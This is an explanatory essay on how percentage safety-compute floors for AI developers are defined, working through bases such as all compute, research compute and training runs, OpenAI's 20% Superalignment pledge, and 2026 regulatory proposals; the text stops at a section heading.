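# What a percentage AI safety floor is a percentage of: defining the compute and labor base

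## What a percentage safety floor is, and why its base matters

A percentage safety floor is a rule that requires an AI developer to devote at least a stated share of its effort to safety work, which aims to make its models less likely to cause harm. A government could impose one by law, or a company could publicly commit to one. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published a set of regulatory proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. It recommends a pilot with a floor of roughly 5 to 20% of a company's compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a company needs to train and run AI models.

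A clear advantage of a percentage over a fixed quantity is that it grows with the company. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab whose installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% for safety provides twice as much compute after six months.

A percentage floor needs a defined total, because "compute" can mean anything from a few big training runs to every chip a company rents. This total is the base, and the compute that counts toward the floor as safety work is the safety count. The company's share is the safety count divided by the base, and the company complies if that share is at least as large as the floor.

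The base can also be staff time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of its safety effort because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The same points about shares and bases apply to staff time as to compute.

### What a frontier lab uses compute for

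A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day. It trains a model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data. The run that produces a model the company releases or uses is a final training run. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use before the company commits to a final run, as they try out ideas at smaller scale, remove one ingredient at a time to see what it contributed (an ablation), and abandon runs that go wrong.

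Inference is the use of chips to run a finished model, which turns an input into an output. Some inference is internal deployment, meaning the company uses its own models. Staff use them to write code, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, run experiments. Internal deployment can be large. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The rest is customer inference, which serves people and firms outside the company, whether or not they pay.

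Research compute consists of final training runs, experiments and internal deployment. All compute is research compute plus customer inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the company's compute bill in nearly the same way, into paying customers, free access, and a remainder for training, research and internal use.

Work in these categories can run on the same hardware. Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". A chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night. The category is therefore a record someone keeps about a job, and a floor defined by category depends on those records.

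Safety is a second label, which can apply to different kinds of job. A trial run that tests whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive is both an experiment and safety work. An agent that reviews other agents' code for sabotage is both internal deployment and safety work. Gan's model sorts compute only by purpose, assigning each unit to one of capability research (work that makes models more powerful), safety research or customers. Someone drafting a floor needs both labels, because the kind of job usually determines what counts toward the base, and the purpose determines what counts as safety.

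### One lab, four percentages

The example lab, an invented company, uses 1,000 units of compute each quarter. A unit could be any fixed quantity of chip time.

| Use | Units per quarter | Of which safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 100 | 0 |
| Experiments | 300 | 25 |
| Internal deployment | 150 | 15 |
| Free users | 100 | 0 |
| Paying customers | 350 | 0 |
| **All compute** | **1,000** | **40** |

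By purpose, the split is 51% capability research, 4% safety and 45% customers, close to the 50%, 5% and 45% that Gan assumes as a starting point. The next step is to divide the lab's 40 safety units by each of four bases and work out what a 20% floor would require on each.

| Base | Size of base | 40 units as a share | 20% floor requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1,000 | 4% | 200 units |
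| Research compute | 550 | 7.3% | 110 units |
| Training plus experiments | 400 | 10% | 80 units |
| Final training runs | 100 | 40% | 20 units |

The lab does the same work in every row. On the widest base it needs five times its current safety compute, while on the narrowest it seems to have twice what the floor requires. (The two lower rows contain a mistake, discussed below.) The result also depends on the base when the floor is much lower. At 5%, the lab passes on research compute, which requires 27.5 units, but fails on all compute, which requires 50.

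Adjusting the percentage can make up for a different base only while the lab's mix of work stays the same. For this lab, 20% of research compute and 11% of all compute both come to 110 units. Suppose the lab rents another 350 units and uses them all to serve paying customers. Research compute is still 550 units, so the first rule still requires 110. All compute is now 1,350 units, so the second rule requires 148.5. Because the company chooses its mix of work, it can influence how much compute each rule requires.

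Coverage of Anthropic's compute figures shows how easily readers can mistake the base of a percentage. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track, among other things, how labs allocate compute. Mint reported that, for one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute behind the part of that research driven by AI itself. Both figures can be right because they have different bases. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported them as 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", depending on the type of research. A reader could easily take that for a share of all Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.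 That share is probably lower. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, which would turn 6% of research compute into something like 4% of the whole. This conversion is rough because it mixes one week of chip use with six months of spending.

### The floor as a formula

Write S for the safety count, C for all the other work in the base, and f for the floor as a fraction, so that 20% is 0.2. The base is S + C, and the rule reads:

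S ≥ f(S + C)

S appears on both sides because safety work is itself part of the base. Subtract fS from both sides, divide by 1 − f, and the rule becomes:

S ≥ C · f/(1 − f)

With a 20% floor, f/(1 − f) is 0.25, so the lab must do at least one unit of safety work for every four units of other work in the base.

The number of units a 20% floor requires depends on where the new safety compute comes from. On research compute, the example lab starts with S = 40 and C = 510. If safety work displaces other research, the base stays at 550, S rises to 110 and C falls to 440. If the lab adds safety work without cutting other research, C stays at 510 and S has to reach 127.5, because each added unit also enlarges the base. The difference grows with the floor. At one third, the lab needs 183 units of safety compute if it displaces other research and 255 if it doesn't.

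With a fixed stock of chips, as in Gan's model, each unit of safety compute added "on top" has to come from either capability research or customers. The example lab would have to take 87.5 units from customers, leaving them 362.5 of their 450, or rent more chips. If a rule requires only "20% of research compute", the company decides where the extra compute comes from.

A research-only base also lets the company meet the floor by cutting capability research. Rearranged, the formula limits capability research to C ≤ S(1 − f)/f, which is 160 units for 40 safety units at a 20% floor. The lab could stop 350 units of capability research, sell that compute to customers, and pass without adding any safety work. This would be a real cut in capability research, which some drafters would welcome, but a drafter who wanted more safety research would get none. If the base is all compute, this option doesn't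 work, because the 350 units stay in the base whoever uses them.

### What is in the count must be in the base

The 40% figure in the table of four bases is a ratio between two separate amounts of compute, not a share of a total, because none of the lab's 40 safety units is part of a final training run. Such a ratio can exceed 100%. For example, a lab with 120 units of safety experiments would score 120% on the same base. The formula also fails here because it assumes that S is part of the base.

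A drafter therefore needs a rule that anything in the safety count must also be in the base. Under this rule, the example lab's safety share is zero if the base is final training runs alone. The 10% figure also breaks the rule, though less visibly, because 15 of the 40 safety units belong to internal deployment, which is outside the base of training plus experiments. The proper share is 25 out of 400, or 6.25%. A 20% floor on that base would require 80 units. The lab would seem to be halfway there with 40, but only 25 count, so it is 55 short.

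| Base | Safety work inside the base | True share | 20% floor, if safety displaces other work | 20% floor, if safety is added on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 40 | 4% | 200 | 240 |
| Research compute | 40 | 7.3% | 110 | 127.5 |
| Training plus experiments | 25 | 6.25% | 80 | 93.75 |
| Final training runs | 0 | 0% | 20 | 25 |

(On all compute, the lab can add safety work on top only with chips it doesn't yet have: 200 more units of them.)

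A company's lawyer might propose a different fix: keep all 40 units in the safety count and add them to the base as well. If the base is final training runs, the result is 40 out of 140, or 28.6%, which meets a 20% floor. The consistency rule, read literally, allows this. But the base now includes the safety part of experiments and internal deployment while omitting the other 410 units in those two categories. A well-written rule therefore includes either all of a category in the base or none of it, and applies the same boundary to the safety count.

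### Shrinking the base and inflating the count

A company can change either the numerator or the denominator of a share by recording some work under a different category, without changing the work itself.

Shrinking the base is the simpler of the two. The obligation is f times the base, so each unit that leaves the base cuts the obligation by f units. Suppose the example lab, under a 20% floor on research compute, has an outside firm use the lab's models to produce training data, and books the 100 units involved as customer inference. Research compute drops from 550 to 450 and the obligation from 110 to 90. The AI Futures Project describes this arrangement as a danger for its own proposals, with an outside company generating data, or running the practice attempts from which a model later learns, and sending the results back to the lab.

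A company can also lobby for a narrower definition that removes a whole category from the base at once, although this doesn't always help as much as it seems to. If internal deployment leaves the base, the obligation falls by 30 units, from 110 to 80. Under the consistency rule, the category's 15 safety units no longer count either, so the lab's shortfall drops only from 70 units to 55. Leaving out a category helps a company only when the safety share inside that category is below the floor, which gives companies a strong incentive to exclude work with no safety in it.

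Inflating the safety count closes the shortfall faster than shrinking the base. If the lab relabels one unit of capability research as safety work, the count rises by one and the base doesn't change, so the shortfall falls by a full unit. Excluding one unit from the base reduces the shortfall by only f, the floor as a fraction. To pass a floor of 20% of research compute with its real 40 units of safety work, the lab could relabel 70 units of capability research or exclude 350 units that contain no safety work. Relabelling one unit reduces the shortfall as much as excluding 1/f units, which is five units at a 20% floor and twenty at 5%, so relabelling has a larger advantage when the floor is low.

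Regulators would also find it hard to catch a company that counts capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project expects them to struggle to distinguish the two, partly because the company knows far more than they do and partly because it expects most research to be a mixture of both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. The group proposes having the company publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and results from the compute it counts as safety work. A company that included capability research would then pay for that research alone but share the benefit with every competitor.

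Publishing the safety work is a clever way to address an inflated count, but it does little about a shrunken base. Readers can see what the company counted as safety work, but not the hundreds of units it left out of the total. To check the total, the same proposal relies on auditors with extensive access inside the company.

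## What past pledges and proposals took their percentage of

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a research team called Superalignment to work on what it called superintelligence alignment, the problem of how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the company's compute pledge. Near the top, just after mentioning the new team, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment.

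"Compute" has no qualifier here, so the base includes chips that serve customers as well as chips for research. But "to date" excludes anything OpenAI secured after July 2023, and frontier labs add chips quickly. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left out "to date" when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", a remark quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported the base as the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the four years the period for securing the compute rather than spending it. That reading is possible, because a company can secure compute years ahead by signing a contract for chips that have not yet been installed.

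### A fixed stock or a growing share

A second hypothetical lab uses 100 units of compute in the year it makes its pledge, then 200, 400 and 800 in the following three years. It has pledged 20%, and its lawyers are deciding what that is a percentage of.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of year 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
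| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 2.1% |

Under the most generous reading, safety researchers get fifteen times as much compute as under the two least generous ones. Only a base that changes with the company's total compute keeps their share at 20%. If they get a fixed 20 units every year, their share halves each time the lab's compute doubles. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the share would fall to 0.3% by year four.

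Whether the lab must provide 20 units once or every year depends on whether a unit is a chip or an amount of chip time. If the lab sets aside a fifth of its chips, safety researchers can keep using them year after year. But if it promised a fifth of one year's chip time, it has met its pledge once it provides that time. OpenAI's wording could mean either a share of its chips or a share of its chip time.

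The base could also include compute contracted for future delivery. Suppose that by the day of the pledge the lab has signed for 100 units in the first year and 200 in each of the next three. It has secured 700 units, and 20% of that is 140, or 35 a year over the four years. That is 4.4% of what the lab actually uses in year four, because it keeps buying chips after the pledge.

A drafter who wants the obligation to grow can avoid these problems with wording such as "in each quarter, at least 20% of the chip-hours the company uses in that quarter". Testing compliance quarterly matters as much as using a base that changes with the company's use. If a company may leave most of the work to the last year, outsiders can't show a breach until that year is over, and OpenAI's four-year period runs to July 2027.

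### One team's budget or the whole problem

In the first version of the promise, "this effort" comes right after the announcement of the team, so a reader would naturally assume the compute is for the team. In the second version, the compute is for a problem rather than a team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company could reasonably count toward the pledge.

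The post also separates the new team's work from existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and from work on misuse, bias and disinformation. The 20% was probably for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did it, and ordinary product safety was in addition to that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the commitment more broadly. In an August 2024 post, which NDTV reproduced, he said the company had committed the compute to "safety efforts across the entire company".

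Even with the same percentage and base, how much a lab must add depends on which work counts. Suppose the second lab, in its first year, already spends 8 of its 100 units on product safety. If only superintelligence alignment counts, it must find 20 new units, bringing its safety work of all kinds to 28. If everything called safety counts, it needs only 12 more.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members left, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. It drew on the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. When it asked for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips between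 budget meetings, senior managers routinely turned it down.

One source told Kahn that there was never a clear metric for the 20%. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike had already complained under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

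Kahn's six sources were anonymous but agreed on the main point, so it's fair to conclude that the team was short of chips. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to say. The team closed about ten months after the pledge. If OpenAI was spreading the 20% evenly over four years, it could have provided only about 4% of the July 2023 stock by then and still been on schedule. The sources also described only one team's allocation, and the written pledge left room for others. The refused requests look worse, but if the pledge let OpenAI provide most of the compute near the end of the four years, it could turn away the team it had set up for the purpose without breaking the pledge, which would then have bound it to little.

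Two months later, Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their wording left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. They asked what percentage OpenAI was actually dedicating only if it answered no, so it could answer yes without giving a number.

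OpenAI said yes in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported this as a promise to keep allocating 20% of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. But Kwon wrote that the commitment covered at least 20% of the resources OpenAI "had secured" in July 2023, and that the company had always meant it for safety efforts in general, not for a specific team. He therefore kept the fixed stock as the base, which most readers had probably forgotten, and widened the work that could count toward the 20%. The four years had also become a "multi-year period", which has no end date.

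An auditor should ask for the amount of compute, whatever the company says about compliance. The senators could have requested the chip-hours OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the total it had used in each year since, and how much of each year's total went to superintelligence alignment and to other safety work. Those numbers would have shown the company's progress under each reading in the table, although they could not yet have shown that a plan to provide most of the compute in later years was behind schedule.

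### A third of the research budget

The base can also be money. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers released a paper on managing AI risks, later published in *Science*. They called on companies and governments to put at least one third of their AI research and development funding into the safety and ethical use of AI systems, Insurance Journal reported.

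A research budget covers both people and chips, so a drafter who uses it as the base doesn't have to choose between compute and labor. It should also leave out the cost of serving customers. But a company has some freedom to decide what the budget includes. It might record a data center as research spending in the year it pays for it, spread the cost over the life of the chips, or treat the building as a general asset outside any research budget.

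The example lab has 1,000 units of compute a quarter and uses 550 of them for research. If each unit costs $1 million and research staff cost another $150 million, its research budget is $700 million. Safety accounts for 40 units of compute and, say, $30 million of pay. That is $70 million, or 10% of the budget, while safety's share of research compute is 7.3%. To raise safety to one third of the budget, or $233 million, the lab would have to move $163 million from other research.

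The company can't meet the one-third floor with people alone. If every researcher switched to safety, safety spending would be $190 million, which is $43 million short. At a lab that spends this much of its research money on chips, a money floor of one third works largely as a compute floor.

The lab could also raise its safety share through accounting alone. Suppose it books safety jobs at a cloud provider's list price of $1.5 million a unit, and other jobs at the $1 million it really pays. Its 40 safety units would appear to cost $60 million, and the safety share would rise from 10% to 12.5% with no change in the work. A money base therefore needs a rule that a chip has the same price whoever uses it.

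The researchers' purpose was also broader than OpenAI's. Work on bias or disinformation, which OpenAI listed separately from superintelligence alignment, could plausibly count as work on ethical use. Ranking the two by their percentages is therefore misleading. For the example lab, 20% of all current compute would cost $200 million a quarter, not much less than one third of the research budget, which is $233 million. The lab could also spend part of that $233 million on staff and on ethics work that has little to do with superintelligence.

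### A safety minimum beside a customer minimum

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals combine two minimums, both percentages of a company's compute. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which the group calls "transparent" research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, compared with the 51% the example lab uses now.

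In this proposal, the safety floor isn't the main limit on capability research. The group says the customer minimum alone would slow frontier development, as would a safety floor if the government set it high enough. It recommends combining them because companies can keep earning revenue while some of the compute they free up goes to safety. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, since a company would have to leave idle any chips it couldn't use for customers.

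The safety floor might eventually reach 25%. The group would start at around 5%, which it considers low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. It would adjust the publication rules until the compute produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor. The 5% is therefore based more on how much error a regulator can tolerate than on how much safety research is needed.

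When the group modeled the effect of the two minimums, it also assumed that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on capability research. The group did not measure this figure, which amounts to counting a fifth of the safety compute as capability compute. The assumption doubles the compute that effectively goes to capabilities, from 5% to 10%.

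The proposal lets a company meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, but it doesn't specify whether donated compute stays in the base. That would need to be settled before the proposal became law. If the example lab donates 200 of its 1,000 units and counts only the remaining 800 in the base, the 25% minimum is 200 units and the lab meets it. If the donation stays in the base, as required by the rule that everything in the safety count must also be in the base, the minimum is 250 units and the lab falls short.

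The other gap is whether the base includes idle chips. Some of a company's chips are always idle, as spares, during repairs or in racks that haven't started work, and the two minimums, 70% and 25%, already add up to 95%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a follow-up from November, puts idle compute at 7% in its sample figures. If the base includes idle chips, a company with that much idle compute can't comply, because the total would be 102%. If the base excludes them, the minimums apply to the remaining 93% and take up about 88% of all compute, which leaves a little under 5% for capability research.

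### From a floor to a cap

Dean and Larsen propose a maximum for capability research rather than a minimum for safety. It would follow a first stage in which companies regularly publish how they use their compute and an independent auditor checks the figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all ways of slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, need such disclosures to work.

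The November proposal defines its base much more exactly than anything before it. The unit is an hour of work by one chip, with different chip models converted to a common standard, which avoids the confusion between chips and chip time in OpenAI's pledge. The base is all the compute a company uses, plus its idle chips. Customer inference has its own category, but if the company trains on the results, Dean and Larsen count that inference as capability work.

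In the proposal's made-up example, capability work takes 66% of a company's compute before the cap and 20% after it. Serving customers goes from 19% to 51%, and research that does little for capabilities goes from 4% to 11%. Only the fall in capability work would be compulsory, so a company could sell all the freed compute to customers and leave its safety research at 4%. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year.

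The 4% in the example is a share of all compute, including idle chips. It is 5.9% of research and development compute, because that base is only 68% of all compute (64% + 4%). If the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse also count as safety work, the share of all compute is 8%.

Dean and Larsen also treat mixed research the opposite way from the August proposal. They define capability compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also helps safety. Under the August proposal, a company could count the same work as safety as long as it published it. The same experiment could therefore help a company meet the August floor and use up its allowance under the November cap, so anyone who combined the two rules would have to decide which definition governs.

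### What companies and governments have signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of it. It sets no share of compute for safety. In an earlier set of voluntary commitments, which the White House coordinated in July 2023 and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, companies promised to advance "ongoing research in AI safety" but did not specify an amount.

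Anthropic's draft federal bill uses dollar amounts to decide which developers it covers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue tops $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research tops $1 billion. The duties in the law firm's summary are testing, safety plans, public reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside review, with no minimum share for safety. Still, a law with that threshold would need to define AI research spending, and a drafter could later use that definition as the base for something like the one-third call.

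Anthropic has also pledged a percentage, but of its shares rather than its compute. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund for purposes such as donations to nonprofits and help with AI's effects on jobs. The fund could get another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The pledge doesn't require Anthropic to run any safety experiments.

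In November 2026 people were still asking for a first commitment of that kind. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, calls for companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do, and to go higher after that. The post gives a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as the strongest public model at the time of a hack earlier that year. Tying the floor to capability instead of a date is sensible, because the obligation would then take effect when models reach that capability. The percentage is less well supported. It comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. Those costs cover building the plant, not running it to sell electricity, so the closest match in an AI company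 is probably the cost of developing models. For the example lab, 25% would be 137.5 units a quarter if taken from research compute and 250 if taken from all compute.

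## Using training and experiment compute as the base

None of these pledges and proposals used training runs alone as the base, although governments have more practice measuring training than any other use of compute. The EU's AI Act normally applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A safety floor could use the same measure, for example by requiring safety compute to be at least 20% of training compute.

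### How to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model. Its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

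The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed of one chip × utilization

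Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that it is typically 20 to 60% for language models. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilization, 1,000 of these chips would take about 42 hours to train the model in the Commission's example.

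Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, explain why regulators like to use training compute. Training a frontier model takes a lot of it, a company can estimate the amount before training starts, and others can check it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford runs of that size.

A floor needs a more accurate number than a threshold does. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That matters little for a threshold, because the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. With a percentage floor, any error in the base changes the obligation by the same proportion. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30%. A lab with a true base of 400 units could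 report 308 within that margin, which would cut a 20% obligation from 80 units to about 62. Metered chip-hours are therefore a better starting point for a floor than either method.

### What a base of final runs misses

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Its follow-up, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), estimates that about $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

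| Base | OpenAI's 2024 spending | 20% floor requires |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| All research and development | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Research and development plus inference | $6.8 billion | $1.36 billion |

Epoch took the totals from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it put research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. It then combined training and research, because it didn't know how OpenAI separated them. For the final runs, it estimated the cost of each model released between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

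The inputs are uncertain, but the main finding holds up well. For GPT-4.5, Epoch's ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run cost about $130 million with every input at its low end and about $1.2 billion with every input at its high end, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. The two-year assumption doesn't matter much either. Final runs would be about 8% of the total if OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, and about 12% if it hadn't spread them at all.

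Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their research spending when they went public. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, though both estimates are very uncertain. All these figures are for spending. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so they are probably a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

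OpenAI's split may also have changed since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than seven times the 2024 total.

A base that counts only final training runs can shrink while research grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A floor tied to the flagship model's final run would have required less safety work while that spending was on course to nearly double.

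Final runs are irregular, too. If the example lab did a year's training in one 400-unit run, a quarterly 20% floor would require 80 units of safety work in the quarter of the run and none in the other three. Nobody knows for certain that a run is final until the company decides what to do with the model. If the company shelves it, the run becomes an experiment and its compute is retroactively removed from the base.

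### Which work to count

Adding experiments to the base solves much of this, but the rule then has to define what counts as an experiment. Two sets of counting rules can help, although both were written for thresholds that apply to single models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles, the first of which is that a developer should count all the compute it uses to develop a model. The European Commission's guidelines set a general rule that companies count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

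The last column of the table gives the treatment that would suit a floor on training plus experiments.

| Compute used for | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | For a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs | Count | Leave out | Count |
| Exploratory research and ablations | Grey area: company explains its choice | Leave out | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
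| Training a teacher model for distillation | Count | Leave out | Count |
| Generating private training data | Count | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
| Earlier training of a reused model | Count, unless it is someone else's open model | Count | Count once, in the quarter it ran |
| Safety tests | Leave out if they only reduce risk | Leave out | Keep in the base |

The Commission leaves out most experiments because it doesn't require companies to count compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training. The same reasoning would exclude an abandoned training run if the company never uses the weights (the parameter values) it produced. Casper and colleagues disagree, arguing that a company that trains several versions of a model and keeps the best one has used the compute for all of them. They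 criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that companies leave out the discarded versions.

Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission here, arguing that discarded experiments advance the field in general more than any one model. That is a fair reason to leave those experiments out of a single model's total. But it is also a reason to count them when the floor covers a whole company's research, because safety work has to keep up with general progress in capabilities.

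The words "by humans" may also cause problems as AI agents take over research. If an agent runs 50 small trials and then adjusts the training method itself, no human has learnt anything, so the exception arguably doesn't apply. Anthony Aguirre's counting rule, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, has a similar cutoff, leaving out trial models that a company discards based on human judgment. Under either rule, a lab might be able to remove compute from its total by having a researcher sign off on what the agent chose.

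Post-training is the further training that follows the main run, for example on samples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. The attempts can take far more compute than the learning. By Erben and colleagues' figures, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute to generate each move as to train on it. A rule that counted only the operations that adjust a model's parameters would leave out nearly all of that compute. The Commission's rule on privately generated data would probably cover the attempts, but companies don't have to count the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

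In distillation, a lab trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Under the Commission's rules, the lab counts the compute the teacher uses to write private training data for the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count both. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had partly learned.

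Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. If it isn't publicly available, the Commission wants companies to count all the compute used to generate it, including for samples they throw away. When a lab generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it counts the compute for all 100. But if it discards the whole batch as a failed experiment, it can count none of that compute. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out data that could be reused to train other models, partly because the compute behind each sample depends on how many others the lab rejected. That makes the compute hard to estimate from a finished dataset, but this matters much less if the company logs the chip-hours of the job that generated the data.

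Products often share a base model, so the same work can be counted twice. Under the Commission's rules, a model's total includes the compute used to train any existing weights it starts from. Suppose a lab trains a base model with 80 units and builds two new models from it with 10 units each. Each new model's total is 90 units, and the two totals add up to 180, although the lab used only 100. An auditor can't get a company's compute base by adding up the totals it reports for its models. Denain and Wu count a shared base model once, and a floor can do the same by counting each chip-hour only in the quarter when the lab used it.

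A percentage floor has to include safety work in its base, because work outside the base can't be part of the safety count. Both sets of rules leave some of this work out. Casper and colleagues exempt work that only reduces risks to society, and the Commission exempts model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These exemptions make sense for a threshold because they keep extra testing from pushing a model over the threshold. Casper and colleagues also require the company to justify in writing, for an auditor, why the exempted work reduces risk without making models more capable. A drafter could require the same for everything in the safety count.

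The choice of rules can almost triple the example lab's floor. Suppose its 300 units of experiments consist of 225 for exploratory and abandoned runs, 50 for teachers and reward models, and 25 for safety. Another 60 units, which it records under internal deployment, generate private training data. Under the Commission's rules, the base is the 100 units of final training plus the 60 units of data generation, so a 20% floor requires 32 units, and none of the lab's safety experiments are in the base. If the lab counts all its training, experiments and data generation, the base is 460 units and the floor requires 92.

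### How a lab could shrink the base

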